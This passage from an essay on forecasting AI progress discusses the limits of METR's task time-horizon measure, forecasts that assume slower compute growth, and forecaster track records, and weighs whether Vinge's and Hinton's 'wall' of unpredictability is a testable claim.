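The 16-hour limit restricts what a test can establish about an existing model, and longer tasks can raise it. This makes it different from a wall of prediction, which concerns models that do not exist yet and would remain even if every current model's horizon were known perfectly. The 16-hour limit still affects forecasting, because a forecaster cannot extend a trend whose latest points are missing or check a forecast that lies above the top of the scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress;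 Everyone's Misreading It* described the same problem with ordinary benchmarks. Nobody could forecast how the AI systems of 2035 would score on a suitably hard test, because nobody had written one.

METR has since tried to raise its ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring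 philosophical arguments.

Adding longer tasks may not be enough to keep the measure useful. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that people can rarely divide a one-hour task among several workers but can usually break a month's work into smaller pieces. Similarly, a hundred short sums take longer than one but are no harder in kind. If most large software projects can be divided this way, a system that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage projects of any size, and "a horizon of one year" would mean little. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that dividing projects up would fully work, since deciding how to divide them is itself a long task.

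### From test tasks to real work

The people METR timed usually came to a task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of jobs from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI models succeeded as often as one would expect from the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon could therefore correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of an experienced employee's work.

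This conversion adds to the uncertainty from the earlier steps. The two fits gave horizons of 70 and 1,600 hours after two years. Dividing those by anything from 5 to 18 gives a range of roughly 4 to 320 hours of experienced work, so the ends differ by a factor of about 80 instead of 23. The exact figures are based on a handful of jobs, but any uncertain conversion would widen the range.

Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make tasks harder, such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. Each feature lowered success by about eight percentage points. Their tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and never more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. But models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that the measured rate of improvement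 may carry over to real work better than the measured level of performance.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically. Companies have aimed reinforcement learning at those subjects, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

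Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|--|--|--|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had estimated in May that Claude Mythos had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

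In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam takes such data as proof that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and argues that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of the real OpenAI tasks that agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. He is clearly right that the forecasts are too high, but the evidence on growth is more mixed. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that success rate, which is below 80%, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

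In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure, because the tasks are contrived and METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample of its peers. Those faults could distort every model's time horizon, but they do less to explain why newer models keep completing tasks that older ones failed.

The final link, from the work AI can do to changes in society, has no standard measure like the doubling time. Those changes depend on which firms adopt the systems, what the systems cost and how people respond, so the forecasts below mostly cover only what AI will be able to do.

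### If compute grows more slowly

Limits on power and spending could slow the growth of compute within a few years. Whitfill and colleagues worked out what this would do to METR's trend. In their model, a system's horizon depends on its effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also need compute. Since both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional:

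future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

In OpenAI's projection of its spending, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In a forecast based on this projection, AI systems reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. They reach 80% success seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because the tasks AI can complete at that success rate are shorter to begin with, so more of the progress towards one-month tasks has to happen after compute growth slows.

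As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms. On a log-log plot, the horizon rose almost in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the highest levels of compute. That fits the model, but the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the result decisive.

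The weakest assumption is that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone. METR's finding at Anthropic counts against the assumption, since progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. But the model also includes compute for experiments, which Anthropic may have increased, so the finding doesn't refute it. For now, the 2033 date is best read as an illustration of how far one plausible change could move a forecast.

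### Where forecasters draw the line

Other forecasters handle the limit in different ways. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts what will happen if nothing hinders progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the task time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus collects public forecasts for two definitions of general AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, looks ahead to 2030.

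| Forecast | How far ahead | Condition | Range |
|--|--|--|--|
| Kwa and colleagues: one-month software tasks | Mid-2029 | The trend since 2019 continues | About two years wide, at 80% confidence |
| Whitfill and colleagues: the same tasks | 2033 | Compute growth slows after 2028, with no acceleration from software alone | A single path |
| AI Futures: growth of the horizon | Two years, for comparison | Nothing hinders progress | 40 to 64 times |
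| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 | Three years between the two medians |
| Metaculus: general AI | August 2028 (weak), October 2032 (strong) | None | Four years between the two definitions |
| *International AI Safety Report*: AI progress | 2030 | None | From a plateau to rapid acceleration |

The narrow ranges hold only under strong conditions. Kwa and colleagues' two-year range covers noise in their tasks, models and methods. It leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real ones, which they say account for most of their uncertainty. The condition that nothing hinders progress may already be in doubt. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in 2026, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's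 chief executive and President Trump did not.

Conditional dates are also easy to misread as dates by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not. The panel's median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, so if half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The medians in the table do not show how widely individual answers varied. The panel's forecasts also differ from Metaculus's partly because the two define AGI differently. The stronger Metaculus definition, unlike the panel's, requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

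The *International AI Safety Report* attaches no condition to its forecast, and so commits to very little. It says that progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. This range is honest, but almost any outcome would fit it. The report is useful because it names the developments to watch, as Vinge's scenarios did.

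These forecasters mark the limit by stating a condition, widening the range or stopping at a chosen year. None of their forecasts contains a date after which prediction becomes worthless. AI Futures also forecasts the period after machines take over AI research, which is where the wall would be if Vinge's argument is right.

### Forecasts that have come due

Few of these forecasts have reached their dates, and the early results are mixed. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's fastest curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. GPT-5.2, released that December, had a 50% horizon of about six hours. The usual ratio between the two measures would put its 80% horizon at an hour and a half at most.

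Forecasts for 2026 have tended to be too cautious. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Zvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and contrasts this with METR's estimate of about 2 at Anthropic. On that measure, Zvi puts events several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although a year earlier the scenario had overestimated how fast the task time horizon would grow.

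The Forecasting Research Institute also said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Ge and colleagues likewise set the ceiling of their S-curve too low. But these are a few cases that people chose to write about, and several concern the same burst of progress, so they are weak evidence that the next forecast will also be too low.

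Cotra's revision also shows how measurement limits can make a prediction hard to judge. METR's January task set could not distinguish a horizon of 24 hours from one of 100 hours. Her new guess can be checked only if the longer tasks added in November can make that distinction.

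## Whether the wall is used as a rhetorical device

Critics of the wall complain that people who invoke it often make no specific claim. By their standard, a statement about the limits of forecasting is rhetorical if it names no quantity, distance or tolerance and no observation could count against it. Cotra's forecast can at least be proved wrong, because she named a number and a date.

One testable claim is that nobody can forecast the price of a transistor to within a factor of 2 more than three years ahead. It includes a quantity, a margin of error and a time horizon, so a run of accurate five-year forecasts would refute it. "The future is unknowable" includes none of these, and its defender could dismiss any number of accurate forecasts by saying that the truly strange part was still to come. A statement without these details may still be true and sincerely believed, but a forecaster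 can't use it.

### Three uses of the claim

Vinge's 1993 essay does better on this test than its most famous phrase, the "opaque wall", which describes only a feeling. Vinge tied the limit to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, gave a range of dates for it and named signs that would suggest it was not coming. He did not say how much error a forecast could have and still count as accurate, but an accurate forecast of life after the event would be evidence against his claim.

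In his 2007 talk, Vinge came much closer to rhetoric. He called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" and said it followed "almost by definition" that long-term thinking would be impractical. If "singularity" partly means something unimaginable, no forecast can refute the claim, because a defender can reply that anything people managed to foresee was not the singularity. Vinge's comparison also relies on the disputed assumption that people would understand superhuman beings as little as a flatworm understands people.

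Vinge didn't keep strictly to this view even in the same talk. He thought settling space would probably be important after a singularity too, which is a forecast about what lies beyond the wall.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to today's AI, gave a recent version. In a 2026 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he compared prediction to driving at night. In clear air, the tail lights of a car twice as far away look a quarter as bright. Fog removes a fixed fraction of the light for every yard it travels, so a car can be easy to see at 100 yards and invisible at 200. Hinton said this is why fog "looks like a wall".

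Even in fog, the position of the wall depends on a tolerance, which is the faintest light the driver can see. If fog removes 99% of the light every 100 yards, 1% remains after 100 yards and 0.01% after 200. Tail lights a hundred times brighter would extend the view by 100 yards at most, much as better measurements extend the forecast horizon of a chaotic system by only a fixed amount.

Hinton's own explanation, however, was that people approximate exponential growth with a straight line or a quadratic curve, which works for a few years and fails badly at ten. Suppose a quantity doubles every year. A quadratic curve that matches its present size, slope and curvature is 16% too low after two years. After ten years it gives 32-fold growth instead of 1,024-fold. This mistake explains why people underestimate exponential growth, but it does not make the growth unpredictable, because a forecaster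 can avoid it by extending the trend on a logarithmic scale.

The podcast's host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, objected that a forecaster would need confidence that the growth would stay exponential. Hinton agreed and suggested looking back ten years and asking how wrong people were then about the present. He said that even enthusiasts like him would not have predicted a model that answers any question at the level of "a not very good expert". This is a rough check, done from memory, and it concerns what AI can do rather than how much computing power there is. Hinton's claim that "nobody" would have predicted this is too strong, since Kurzweil had forecast in 1999 that a machine would pass as human by 2029, but he is surely right that most people in the field were surprised.

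A few months earlier, Hinton had said in a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders that people can see clearly for "a year or two" but have no idea what will happen ten years out (Fore, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*). He also said that he did not expect AI to create nearly as many jobs as it eliminated, and on the podcast he suspected that AI would eventually surpass people at everything, one area at a time. He gave no dates for either forecast, but he could not have made them if he literally had no idea what would happen.

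| Use | What becomes unpredictable | How far ahead | What would count against it |
|--|--|--|--|
| Vinge, 1993 | The world after superhuman intelligence | At an event expected between 2005 and 2030 | Accurate forecasts of that world, once it exists |
| Vinge, 2007 | Events after the singularity | At the same event, in the "fairly near future" | Almost nothing, if "unimaginable" is part of the definition |
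| Hinton, 2025–26 | What AI will do, and its effects | Somewhere between two and ten years | Accurate ten-year forecasts |

None of the three versions specifies how large an error would refute it, but only the 2007 version is almost impossible to refute. Hinton's is the easiest to test because it gives the wall's distance in years, which does not depend on whether superhuman machines arrive.

### Complaints about the effect on discussion

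In the 1990s, Sandberg objected that many discussions end when someone declares that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as religious believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He was criticizing the Transcension, the idea that humanity will become something incomprehensible. He considered it the most dangerous of his three meanings of "singularity" because it was the most overwhelming, and he thought it made many people feel helpless. The Wall, as he defined it, need not end discussion, because people can still ask where the limit lies and what they can predict beyond it.

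Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because doing so tended to create "a mental block". He wrote this nine years before Vinge's "almost by definition", but his criticism fits that phrase well. Bostrom tried to get past the block by listing things that people could still predict.

Neither man measured how often the claim stops a discussion. It did not stop the long 1998 debate about Vinge's idea, much of which was about what people could still predict.

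The novelist David Brin, who also took part in that debate, focused more on why the idea attracts people. He placed it in a long tradition of hopes that humans can reach a higher state. Most people had sought this through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, but over the previous century some had looked to science and technology. His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter and colonies in space. He observed that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society.

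This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a belief can have suspicious origins and still be true. Brin's examples are promises of a better world, while the wall is a claim about ignorance. It can accompany such a promise, and may even help its proponents avoid awkward questions, but it can just as easily accompany a warning. Brin believed that a singularity was highly likely, partly because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", though that is a reason to hope for one and hardly evidence that it will happen.

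### Receding and convenient dates

The economist John Quiggin made a different complaint on 19 October 2026. His post *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which mostly reprints his 2005 review of a book by Kurzweil, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke is that the predicted date moves back a year every year. If so, a wall tied to that date would never arrive, and nobody could test it.

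A related suspicion is that forecasters choose dates to suit themselves. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, listed people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, they had all chosen dates close to their seventieth birthdays. In 2007 Kelly, who also argued that exponential curves have no knee, generalised this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall near the latest date on which they could come true within the forecaster's lifetime.

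Kelly's evidence was anecdotal. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested both suspicions on a larger collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for a partial or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to use judgement for phrases such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline.

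Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Chance would give about the same share if the dates were spread evenly over fifty years, because a window of five years either side covers eleven of those years. Kelly's law covers only favourable predictions, so the test did not match it exactly, but a strong tendency to predict dates near the end of one's own life should still have been visible.

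The other suspicion had more support, since 34 of the 95 dates (36%) were 16 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote. One explanation Armstrong and Sotala discuss is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their current career. The data fit this explanation but do not show anyone's motives.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts chose almost the same distances, which seemed to show that expertise was useless. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the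 error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

The total of 34 does not depend on that column. But a new analysis by Armstrong, which Grace published with her correction, shows that the pattern varies greatly between groups.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|--|--|--|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
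| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The group working on general AI was the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect quick success are more likely to enter the field. The new window is wider than the old one but contains the same share of the predictions, so the cluster may be less distinct than it first appeared.

Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a warning about the more recent ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the failed group could include only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012. Few of those dates could have been very distant when the predictions were made.

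A forecaster can keep pushing back a predicted date in good faith. Suppose human-level AI requires an insight that has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it is still missing after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about one half. An honest forecaster would then have given a median date twenty years ahead in 1960, 1980 and 2000.

Individual forecasters also tend to change their dates less than Quiggin's joke suggests. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 for a machine that passes as human, and Vinge's range still ends in 2030. Both dates are now much less than twenty years away. Among current forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 fit the joke, while Metaculus's 2032 does not, although the two sources define general AI differently.

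Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions of when AI will arrive. These predictions often differed by fifty years, which is good evidence that the date is hard to predict and that Vinge's distance is uncertain. But a wall would have to show up in forecasts of what happens after AI arrives, which their analysis does not cover.

Quiggin raised a stronger objection in his 2005 text. He argued that computing had advanced extremely fast, while progress in most other areas of technology had become very slow. Kurzweil's book, for example, had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. If he is right, anyone who predicts a wall has to say which parts of life it applies to, because rapid progress in computing need not make transport any harder to forecast.

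### What can be said for the claim

Some statements that critics dislike are honest remarks about where a method stops working. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning lots of work and money, from progress that needs new insight. They call Moore's law the ultimate example of grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady trend. By contrast, mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters have argued that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain power, without showing that AI needs no further insight. It is more honest for them to admit that they cannot predict a date from the compute curve.

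Such an admission also guards against false precision. Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident about their innovations for 2000, so a warning would have helped their readers. But a warning that nobody has any idea what will happen more than twenty years ahead would be too strong, because in Mullins's study even forecasts that far ahead succeeded more often than she estimated random guesses would.

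A vague limit can also be made testable by replacing its sweeping conclusion with the nearest claim that evidence could refute, as Armstrong and Sotala suggest. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of a certain logical statement about itself. They replace this with the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems that the programmers of advanced AI will have to solve. They warn that the original author may reject the substitute, and that it usually rules out fewer possible futures.

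Someone could test Hinton's fog in the same way, by collecting forecasts written in 2026 that give a year for some development in AI and scoring them with Mullins's 30% rule. On Hinton's view, forecasts for 2028 should do much better than random guesses, but forecasts for 2036 should not. If a third or more of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, there would be no wall at ten years for developments of that kind.

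Vinge's version has to be tested differently, by comparing forecasts made equally far in advance for dates before and after superhuman AI arrives. If he is right, only the forecasts for dates after its arrival should fail. This test will be possible only if people write down such forecasts, which believers in the wall have little reason to do.

### Is planning futile, or is caution necessary?

People have drawn opposite practical conclusions from unpredictability. Vinge concluded that a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical. Hinton thinks people should be "thinking hard" about what is in the fog. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also wants people to prepare. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he wrote that AI able to build its own successor without human help would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". He put the chance of such AI at about 60% by the end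 of 2028, and 30% for 2027. Three weeks later, in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), he urged people to decide in advance what they want from the technology, so that they would not merely have to react.

The conclusion that planning is futile depends on the further assumption that a plan helps only if the planner can foresee events in some detail. This is often false. A household can benefit from a fire extinguisher without knowing when or where a fire will start. The conclusion also requires near-certainty that the unpredictable event will happen. By Clark's estimate, there is about a 40% chance that it will not happen by the end of 2028, in which case ordinary plans would keep their value at least until then.

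The case for caution assumes that people can do something now to make a bad outcome less likely or less severe. A claim that delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, for example, is itself a forecast about the far side of the wall, although it gives no details of life there. Bostrom's point that total ignorance would leave no reason for precautions applies here too. Drivers slow down in fog because they know that there may be other cars ahead and that slower collisions do less harm. Without any such knowledge, they would have no reason to brake.

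Clark's advice depends on knowledge of this kind. He expects computers to remain scarce for at least the next few years, which would let societies choose which uses of AI to favour. He also describes what he would expect after AI began improving itself, including a machine economy separate from the human one and a large share of computing moved into space. As a warning, he cites the societies that reacted too late to the exponential spread of COVID-19. The epidemic's growth had already made the danger visible, so the example supports acting early on a forecast, but it is little help in deciding what to do when no forecast is possible.
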